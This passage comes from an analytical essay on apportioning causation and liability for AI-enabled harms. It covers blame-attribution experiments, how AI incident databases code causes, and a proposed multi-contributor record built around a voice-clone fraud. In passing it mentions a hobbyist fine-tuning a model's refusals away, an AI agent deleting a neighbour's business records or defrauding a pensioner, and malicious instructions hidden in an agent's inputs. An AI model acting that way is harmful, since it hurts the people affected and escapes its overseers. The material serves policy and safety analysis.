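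Participants rated Brown higher than the AI both when he specified the crime and the AI carried it out, and when the roles were reversed. In earlier research where both parties were human, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found that people usually rate the one who carries out a harmful instruction above the one who gives it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less free to refuse. If so, people would probably treat the voice model as the fraudster's instrument, and few would see it as an intervening cause of the theft.

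None of these stories includes anyone who made the AI, so they do not test whether Brown's choice clears a developer.

### Adding a careless developer

Carro and Lagnado therefore added a developer to two of the stories and recruited another 160 people, keeping 159. In the malicious version, which 81 people read, Brown again told the AI to hack the bank. The developer's security tests had shown that the system could identify banking infrastructure and suggest ways to attack it, but the developer released it anyway to get ahead of competitors.

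In the innocent version, which 78 people read, Brown asked only for money and went grocery shopping while the AI worked unsupervised. The developer had not done enough security testing, and experts said that proper tests could have anticipated the failure. These are the average ratings:

| Question | Malicious user: Brown | Developer | AI | Innocent user: Brown | Developer | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
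| How far did it cause the losses? | 86 | 78 | 54 | 38 | 82 | 73 |
| How much blame does it deserve? | 88 | 78 | 49 | 36 | 82 | 68 |
| How well could it foresee them? | 71 | 81 | 53 | 25 | 62 | 61 |
| How likely were they without it? | 59 | 29 | 24 | 57 | 28 | 19 |

The malicious version is the most relevant to misuse. Brown acted freely, deliberately and knowingly, yet participants gave the developer a causal rating of 78. The eight-point gap between the developer's rating and Brown's narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054, against the usual threshold of 0.05). This does not show that people regard the two as equal causes, and participants did blame Brown significantly more. But a rating of 78 is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary people stop tracing causation at the last free wrongdoer.

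A supporter of the doctrine can fairly reply that the question made it too easy to call the developer a cause, because participants rated each party on a separate scale and never had to choose one. Hart and Honoré were explaining why people single out one condition as *the* cause, and a participant who gave Brown 86 and the developer 78 might still name Brown if allowed only one answer. But this reply does not help much in court, because the but-for test, the NESS test and the rules on shared fault all allow for several causes, and courts don't ask juries to choose just one.

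Comparing the two versions tests more directly whether a criminal choice reduces the developer's causal role. The developer's rating was 78 when Brown was malicious and 82 when he was innocent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the developer also behaved worse in the malicious version, since it knew of the danger and released the system anyway. Brown's crime may have lowered the developer's rating while the developer's recklessness raised it by a similar amount.

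Surprisingly, people rated the losses as fairly likely even without the malicious Brown (59), but much less likely without the developer (29). When the story had not mentioned a developer, the rating without Brown was only 24. Perhaps learning that the system could attack banks made people expect somebody else to use it that way. They still rated Brown the greater cause, so they were not simply applying a but-for test. Their answers fit the NESS test better, because Brown gave the instruction, whatever another user might have done.

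Carro and Lagnado report in their summary that adding the developer reduced the causal ratings of the user but not of the AI. However, the rating of Brown, the user, fell only in the innocent version, from 51 to 38, and not when he was malicious. Even in the innocent version, the evidence for a difference between the user and the AI is weak, because the AI's rating also fell, from 80 to 73, and the two drops did not differ significantly.

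Another of their experiments suggests a simpler explanation, that people may partly be spreading responsibility over however many parties a story names. They told 160 people that the AI consisted of a language model, which planned the hack, and a separate tool, which carried it out. Nobody new had done anything wrong, but the innocent Brown's causal rating fell to 25, twice as large a fall as the developer had produced. A lawyer could use this tendency to make a client look less important by describing the rest of the chain in detail.

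### Mock jurors who blamed the AI

Participants readily called the AI a cause, but a court cannot order an AI system to pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what mock jurors do with the fault they would otherwise have assigned to the AI.

Their 199 participants lived in the United States and had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers first taught them a simple definition of legal fault, which combined lack of care, the but-for test and foreseeability. Each participant then judged two of four stories, all about a loss of $100,000:

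- A fan clones an influencer's voice to make recordings in which she pretends to be a kidnap victim, and shares them on a forum. An unknown scammer plays one to her husband, who pays a ransom.
- A man with kidney disease ignores a warning on an AI diet plan, adds the weekly fast that a friend suggested, and ends up in hospital.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long passages for strangers. The author loses a book deal.
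- A restaurant owner asks an AI to speed up his website, and it deletes his neighbour's business records from a server they share.

Participants assigned percentages of fault to the victim, the user, the company that built and ran the AI, and the AI itself. About 36 per cent gave the AI some fault in at least one story. Participants faulted the AI much more often in the stories about the novel and the deleted records, where its output or action caused the loss, than in those about the kidnapping and the diet.

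The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it. One participant had first assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Without the AI, the participant assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user. Removing the AI therefore helped the company that made it, and the victim would recover $15,000 less under a rule that reduces damages by the victim's share of the fault.

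In 71 of the 97 cases where someone had blamed the AI (73 per cent), at least part of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or user, although all of it could have gone to the company. That figure overstates the shift, because anyone who scales up the remaining percentages will give everybody a little more. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 cases (27 per cent). The number of cases is small, but it is enough to doubt that jurors who blame a machine will automatically transfer the blame to its maker.

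Participants otherwise paid close attention to who should and could have prevented the harm. In 84 per cent of comparisons between two parties who had both contributed unintentionally, participants assigned at least as much fault to the one with more of a duty or ability to prevent the harm. This is closer to the foresight view than to the autonomy doctrine, although participants had been trained to consider care and foreseeability.

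In a final stage, some participants learned about liability rules under which crossing a certain percentage of fault can shift tens of thousands of dollars from one party to another. Few changed their answers enough to cross that threshold. One who did raised the company's share from 10 per cent to exactly the 51 per cent needed, on the assumption that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, although the story contained no such promise.

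The kidnapping story is a weak test of the autonomy doctrine, even though it involves a criminal who chose to misuse what a careless person had made available. Participants put most of the fault on the fan, who knew nothing of the scam. But the form had no line for the scammer, and the shares had to add up to 100, so the result is little evidence of whether the scammer's choice would have cleared the fan.

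### Would jurors clear the voice lab?

The evidence suggests that many jurors would be willing to call the lab a cause of the fraud if they thought it had been careless. It is hard to say how willing, because the developer in the bank story was unusually unsympathetic. Carro and Lagnado told participants as a fact that the developer knew its system could help attack banks and that it put speed first. In a real trial, the two sides would dispute what the lab knew, what its tests meant and whether better refusals would have survived an hour of retraining.

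Neither study included a careful developer for comparison. Some of the 78 points may reflect the developer's carelessness, and some may reflect only that it made the thing. If people would give a careful developer 70 points, common sense would support a much harsher rule than negligence law, and courts would have good reason not to follow it.

The bank story had no fine-tuner either. A hobbyist who had deliberately removed the refusals would give jurors another person to blame. Adding him to the story might lower the lab's rating, as splitting the AI into two parts seemed to lower Brown's, or it might not change it.

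The samples are also narrow. All the participants lived in Britain or the United States, took part through an online survey site and read a story that took a minute or two. The mock jurors all had degrees, unlike many real jurors. Nobody in either study had to persuade other jurors, face the pensioner in court or make a decision that would cost anyone money.

A better test of the doctrine would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could keep the developer's conduct the same, make the user innocent in one version and malicious in another, and see whether the developer's rating falls. They could then repeat both versions with a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution. They could also ask half the participants whether the developer should pay and the other half whether it was a cause, to see how far people separate the two questions.

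## How incident databases should record several causes

Officials and journalists mostly see totals rather than evidence about single cases, and these totals often come from AI incident databases. The databases collect reports of harm so that people can find out what went wrong and stop it happening again. Booth (2026), for instance, used one to report in TIME that AI incidents had risen 50 per cent year over year from 2022 to 2024. Whoever designs the fields of such a database decides how many causes it can record for each harm.

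### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) turns news stories, court filings and other public documents into short records. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AIID added 148 records between May and July 2026, ending with Incident 1618. The AIID has since listed an Incident 1824. These numbers don't measure how often AI causes harm. Atherton, who edits the database, says that one cluster of records about Kosovo exists partly because he went looking for older local reports. According to slides from NIST, the US standards institute, most incidents of harm from AI go unreported.

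The current rules are in the October guide by Atherton and McGregor (2026), *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. An event qualifies if much the same harm would probably not have happened without the AI system. The system "need not be the sole or dominant cause", and the guide allows for responsibility to be spread among developers, deployers, institutions and users.

That is a but-for test, so an editor who applied it literally might leave out a fraud that the fraudster could have committed with a rival model. Editors presumably avoid this problem by imagining a world with no voice cloning at all. The NESS test would also avoid it.

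Each record has fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved, and each field can hold several names. "Deployer" has a wider meaning here than usual and includes anyone who used the system, even an attacker.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1505* closely resembles the voice case. In May 2026, a mother in Martinez, California, reportedly wired $5,400 to Mexico after hearing what she took to be her kidnapped daughter's voice. The entry lists the deployers as "Scammers" and "Fake kidnapping scammers", and the developers as "Deepfake technology developers" and "Synthetic audio generation technology developers", which are categories, not companies. The editors recorded a $15,000 fraud in Florida in much the same way (*Incident 1217*).

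An older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* listed the developer as unknown for almost half of reported incidents. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out routine "Unknown" tags, so a reader may be unable to tell whether a missing entry means that nobody else contributed or that the other contributors were never identified.

Researchers have added three more classification schemes. The CSET scheme, from a research centre at Georgetown University, mainly describes the harm. Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) covers what a system was for, how it worked and which technical failure contributed. The third comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks described in earlier documents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the three covers the whole database.

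GMF's separate labels for "known" and "potential" causes are especially useful. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, which introduced GMF, Pittaras and McGregor admit that outsiders seldom know exactly what caused an incident.

### One cause per incident

MIT's causal taxonomy has three fields. *Entity* is whoever or whatever a report presents as the main cause: a human, an AI or something else. *Intent* is whether the outcome was expected, and *timing* is whether the risk arose before or after deployment. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives these counts from an older run:

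| Field | Counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699, human 281, other 8 | 988 |
| Intent | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 | 988 |
| Timing | Post-deployment 958, pre-deployment 22, other 8 | 988 |

The totals match because every incident has exactly one value in each field. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents, according to its page *How is AI harming us?*. The Initiative reports that about half are intentional and only 2 per cent are pre-deployment, and that the shares labelled intentional and human have risen every year since 2021.

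*RiskNet* (2026), a dataset built from news reports, has the same limit. An incident can have several tags for the kind of risk, such as privacy and fraud, but only one causal tag.

### The OECD's reporting form

The OECD's 2025 form for reporting AI incidents has 29 criteria, seven of them compulsory (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, 2025). Reporters must say how the AI system relates to the incident. The answers include "direct cause", "contributing factor", "human error" and a combined option for overreliance and intentional misuse, and reporters can tick more than one.

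This is better than a single label, but the form is vague about who was involved. It has one optional text box for the organisations that developed or deployed the system, and a checkbox for wrongful use with space for a short explanation.

The OECD also runs a monitor that classifies news stories automatically. Its entry *AI Voice Cloning Scam Defrauds Florida Woman of $15,000* (2025) appears to describe the same fraud as Incident 1217. The entry states that the use of voice cloning "directly caused financial harm to the victim". On the AIID record, the MIT label for the main cause is "Human". Both are defensible, since the fraud required both the tool and people to use it. But a researcher comparing the two collections might think they disagree about what happened.

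### Coding the voice fraud

Suppose the police recover the fraudster's computer, find the hobbyist's altered model on it, and a newspaper names everyone involved. An editor with that much information would probably code the fraud like this:

| Scheme | Likely coding | The lab | The hobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID's own fields | Deployer: the fraudster. Harmed: the pensioner and the grandson | Named as a developer | Named as another developer, with no sign that he altered the lab's model |
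| CSET | A financial loss that has occurred, linked to the AI system | Can appear among the entities involved | Can appear there too |
| GMF | Purpose: imitating voices. Technical failure: probably none | Disappears | Disappears, unless the coder treats the missing refusals as a failure |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Human, intentional, post-deployment | Disappears | Disappears |
| OECD form | Contributing factor and intentional misuse, with wrongful use ticked | In an optional text box | In the same box, if one hobbyist counts as an organisation |

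An editor would usually know much less. The pensioner heard a familiar voice on the telephone and does not know what software produced it. The AIID record would then list the lab only as "Voice cloning technology developers". No scheme would record the hobbyist, because nobody would know that anyone had altered a model.

### How "human, intentional" becomes a doctrine

A coder who must choose one main cause of a fraud will nearly always choose the fraudster. That answer is sensible, and the autonomy doctrine gives the same one, but problems arise when people read it as a finding about responsibility. The database's introduction to the MIT scheme encourages this reading by describing the field as "the entity responsible for the risk", although the definition further down the page refers to the main cause.

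If 100 frauds like the pensioner's each involved a lab whose refusals were carelessly weak, a database would label all 100 human, intentional and post-deployment. An official who used those labels to work out how often decisions before release had contributed would get a rate of zero, when the true rate was 100 per cent. If the labs then built better refusals and the number of frauds fell to 60, the database would still label all 60 human and intentional, and the labels would not show that the labs had caused the fall.

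"Human" is also a broad label. Its definition covers people who choose poor training data as well as people who misuse a system, so the label applies equally to the lab, the hobbyist and the fraudster, and only the other two fields point to the fraudster.

The taxonomy's designers meant it for risks described in documents, and Sidhu and colleagues list adapting such schemes to real incidents as an unsolved problem. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also warns that its patterns are only indicative. The older run didn't follow the doctrine consistently either. It had 416 intentional incidents but only 289 incidents whose main cause was human or "other", so at least 127 intentional incidents had an AI as the main cause. Some of these may involve systems designed to do harm.

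The share of human, intentional incidents may well be rising because scams are becoming more common, or because editors are more interested in them. The rise can't show that developers are contributing less.

An incident database has to record each contributor's answers separately. If coders simply ticked several values in each field, the voice fraud would become "human; intentional and unintentional; pre-deployment and post-deployment", and a reader could not tell that the lab was careless before release and the fraudster acted deliberately after it.

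### Porter and colleagues' diagrams

Porter and colleagues diagram responsibility using statements of the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". An actor is a person, an institution or an AI system. An occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence. An asterisk marks an AI system's own decisions, actions and omissions to distinguish them from human ones. A labelled line shows which of their four senses of responsibility applies. For the causal lines, they suggest the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test.

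Porter and colleagues give the example of a crewless cargo ship that loses contact with its remote operator in heavy rain. Salt covers its poorly maintained cameras, its collision-avoidance system fails to recognise another vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die. MIT's labels for this incident would probably be "AI, unintentional, post-deployment". Porter and colleagues find six parties with possible legal duties, including the ship's owner, its manufacturer, the sensor manufacturer and the communications provider. They do not mark any cause, including the one nearest the collision, as the most important.

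In a diagram of the voice case, causal lines would run from the lab to its decision to release the weights, from the hobbyist to his retraining, and from the fraudster to the call. If the lab had a duty to test the model, it would also have a line for its role. Porter and colleagues hold a party morally responsible only if it could have chosen otherwise and foreseen the result. To deserve blame, it must also have failed in a duty or in the care people owe one another. The fraudster clearly meets all these conditions, but whether the lab does depends on what it could foresee and how careful it was.

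A diagram like this is useful for thinking through one case, but a thousand of them are hard to search or count. The notation also has no way to show how strong the evidence is for each line.

### Methods from accident investigation

Engineers have long distrusted the idea of a single root cause. They draw a *fault tree*, with the harm at the top and the events that could produce it below, and mark whether each step requires all of the events beneath it or any one of them. In the voice case, the loss requires both a convincing call and a pensioner who believes it. The call requires a fraudster and a suitable model, which could be either the hobbyist's version or a rival's.

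A minimal cut set is a combination of events that is enough to cause the harm but would not be if any one event were removed. Each event is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, much as in the NESS test. However, a fault tree shows every way a harm *could* happen, while the NESS test identifies the ways it did. The tree for the voice case therefore includes the rival model that nobody used, which is useful for preventing the next fraud but misleading for assigning liability for this one.

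STAMP, which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of component failures. An investigator asks who was meant to control each danger, what they knew and why their controls were inadequate. This approach suits omissions well, such as a hosted service's failure to look for accounts cloning strangers' voices.

The most pessimistic idea from this field is normal accident theory, according to which severe accidents in complex systems are inevitable over time. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses the theory to argue for better incident reporting after release. The theory fits misuse less well because a fraudster, unlike a component that interacts badly with others, will look for another route if a lab blocks one.

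Sidhu and colleagues describe a 2025 framework by Carson Ezell and two co-authors for investigating AI agents. It sorts the causes of an agent's behaviour into three groups. System factors include the agent's training data, contextual factors include the tools it could use and any malicious instructions hidden in what it read, and cognitive errors include misunderstanding a request. The framework also specifies which logs an investigator needs.

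Suppose a user tells an agent to raise £10,000 quickly, and it defrauds a pensioner. An investigator would check whether training had taught the agent to ignore the law, whether it should have had access to a telephone line, and how it interpreted the request. These checks could reveal much about the developer's part, but they would reveal less about whether the user wanted a fraud. They would reveal nothing about his intent if he ran the agent on his own computer and deleted the logs.

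The European Commission's reporting form has a different gap. Sidhu and colleagues report that it begins with open questions such as "What went wrong with the system?" and leaves definite root causes to a later report. It is sensible to wait for evidence, but in a case of misuse, a company could truthfully answer that nothing went wrong with the system.

### A record with several causes

The record below is an invented example. It lists contributors separately, as Porter and colleagues' diagrams do, and grades the evidence as GMF does. In the example, the police recovered the fraudster's computer, he had downloaded the altered model from a public hub, and the lab had skipped an afternoon of testing.

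| Contributor and role | Act or omission | NESS status | Knowledge | Available precaution | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab (developer) | Released the weights with refusals that an hour's training removes | Release: yes. Weak refusals: yes, if careful ones would have lasted longer than an hour | Knew that people clone voices to steal, but not about this hobbyist or fraudster | Test the refusals and strengthen them, or withhold the weights | Release: strong. Weak refusals: moderate, from an outside test |
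| The hobbyist (fine-tuner) | Trained the refusals away and published the result | Yes, because the original model refused the fraudster's request | Knew that the refusals were gone. Purpose unknown | Keep the altered version to himself | Strong, because anyone can test the two versions side by side |
| The hub (distributor) | Hosted the altered version without testing it | Hosting: yes. Lack of testing: not established | No sign that staff knew about this model | Test uploaded voice models for impersonation | Download: strong. Effect of testing: weak, because he might have found a copy elsewhere |
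| The fraudster (user) | Cloned the grandson's voice and made the call | Yes | Knew what the model did and intended the loss | Not commit the fraud | Strong, from his computer and the bank transfer |

**Blame and liability (separate field).** The fraudster: convicted of fraud, according to the court's judgment. The lab, the hobbyist and the hub: no finding.

The lab and the hub each have two entries under NESS status, one for what they did and one for the aspect of it that may have been wrongful. "Not established" is a valid entry and should not be counted as "no". Before the police found the computer, the first two rows would have read "unknown developer" and "possible fine-tuner", which would still have helped later researchers know what to look for.

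Editors would record a finding of blame only when a court, a regulator or another named body had made one, and would name that body. They should also fill in the causal columns before recording blame, or have different people do each, because the experiments on ordinary judgements suggest that someone who already blames the lab may be quicker to see it as a cause.

Somebody has to decide who gets a row, so the record isn't purely causal. The pensioner and the grandson also pass the NESS test, but neither did anything wrong, and a row for a victim who was "too trusting" would be cruel and useless. The bank would get a row if a report showed that it had ignored an obviously suspicious payment.

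With records like this, a researcher could find the percentage of frauds to which a removable safeguard contributed, or in which a fine-tuner had altered the model. The percentages for all contributors would add up to more than 100 because one fraud can have several contributors. They should therefore not be read as shares of responsibility, and a record with four rows does not imply that each party is a quarter to blame.

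### The work involved

CSET's experience shows how much work recording several causes could take. Two people classified each incident independently, colleagues reviewed the results and someone spot-checked them, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page. CSET classified nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, about 12 a month, and then stopped. The database added about 49 incidents a month in mid-2026.

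Language models can fill in forms far more cheaply than people can, but they can't identify a fine-tuner from a news story that doesn't name one. Databases could more realistically keep full records only for severe incidents and recurring patterns such as voice fraud. Other incidents could have a short list of roles, each marked known, suspected or unknown.

### Disagreement between coders

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts classified the same ten incidents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, their agreement was 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for risk level under the EU's AI Act. On the causal labels, all eight language models tested matched the experts' final agreed answers more often than the experts had initially matched each other. These figures are rough because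 the pilot covered only ten incidents.

Coders can also agree on every label and still fail to record the cause. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and a second engineer gave identical labels to all 20 incidents they compared. Two of the incidents involved legal advice or citations that a model had invented, and both coders filed them under their consequence, legal liability, rather than the mechanism that produced them.

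A record with several rows gives coders more to disagree about, but their disagreement is easier to interpret if the measure gives credit for partial agreement. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how people respond to incidents, allowed up to five labels for each record and had two people independently check 300 records. It scored each pair of answers by dividing the number of labels they shared by the number of different labels used in either answer. If one coder names the lab, the hobbyist and the fraudster, and another names only the last two, they score 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67, whereas a rule that counts only exact matches would give them zero.

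Whether the lab's weak refusals count as a NESS cause depends on how long better ones would have lasted, and two careful coders could disagree about that even with the same evidence. If they do, the database should keep both answers and the reasons for each.

### Defamation and reluctance to report

A false "yes" beside a company's name is damaging. AIID protects itself partly by labelling its fields "alleged" and by recording allegations without ruling on them. That helps, but English law generally treats someone who repeats a defamatory allegation as if they had made it. The hobbyist is the hardest case because he is a private person with few ways to respond. Editors could call him "a hobbyist" unless a court had named him, since omitting his name would remove almost nothing that helps prevent future fraud.

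*From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which analysed 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database, found that having an identifiable responsible party did not necessarily lead to more accountability, so naming people may also achieve less than hoped.

More detail could make companies less willing to report at all. An employee of the lab who filled in the column for available precautions would be giving the pensioner much of the material for a lawsuit, and keeping blame in a separate field would not stop a lawyer from reading the rest. American aviation partly solves this problem by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. AI companies could likewise send the full record to a confidential body, which would publish the causes without the names.

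The pensioner would be worse off under that arrangement, because a claimant needs the details that companies most want to keep confidential. A fair version would protect only the report. A court could still obtain the lab's test results and emails, as it could have if nobody had reported anything.

Long records could also mislead readers in the other direction. In the bank hack experiments, people rated an innocent user as less of a cause once the story divided the AI into two parts. If incident records have a similar effect, a fraudster in a list of four contributors will look less important than one listed alone, even though he did the same thing. Putting his row first and stating his intent plainly would probably help, and researchers could test that before a database adopts the format.
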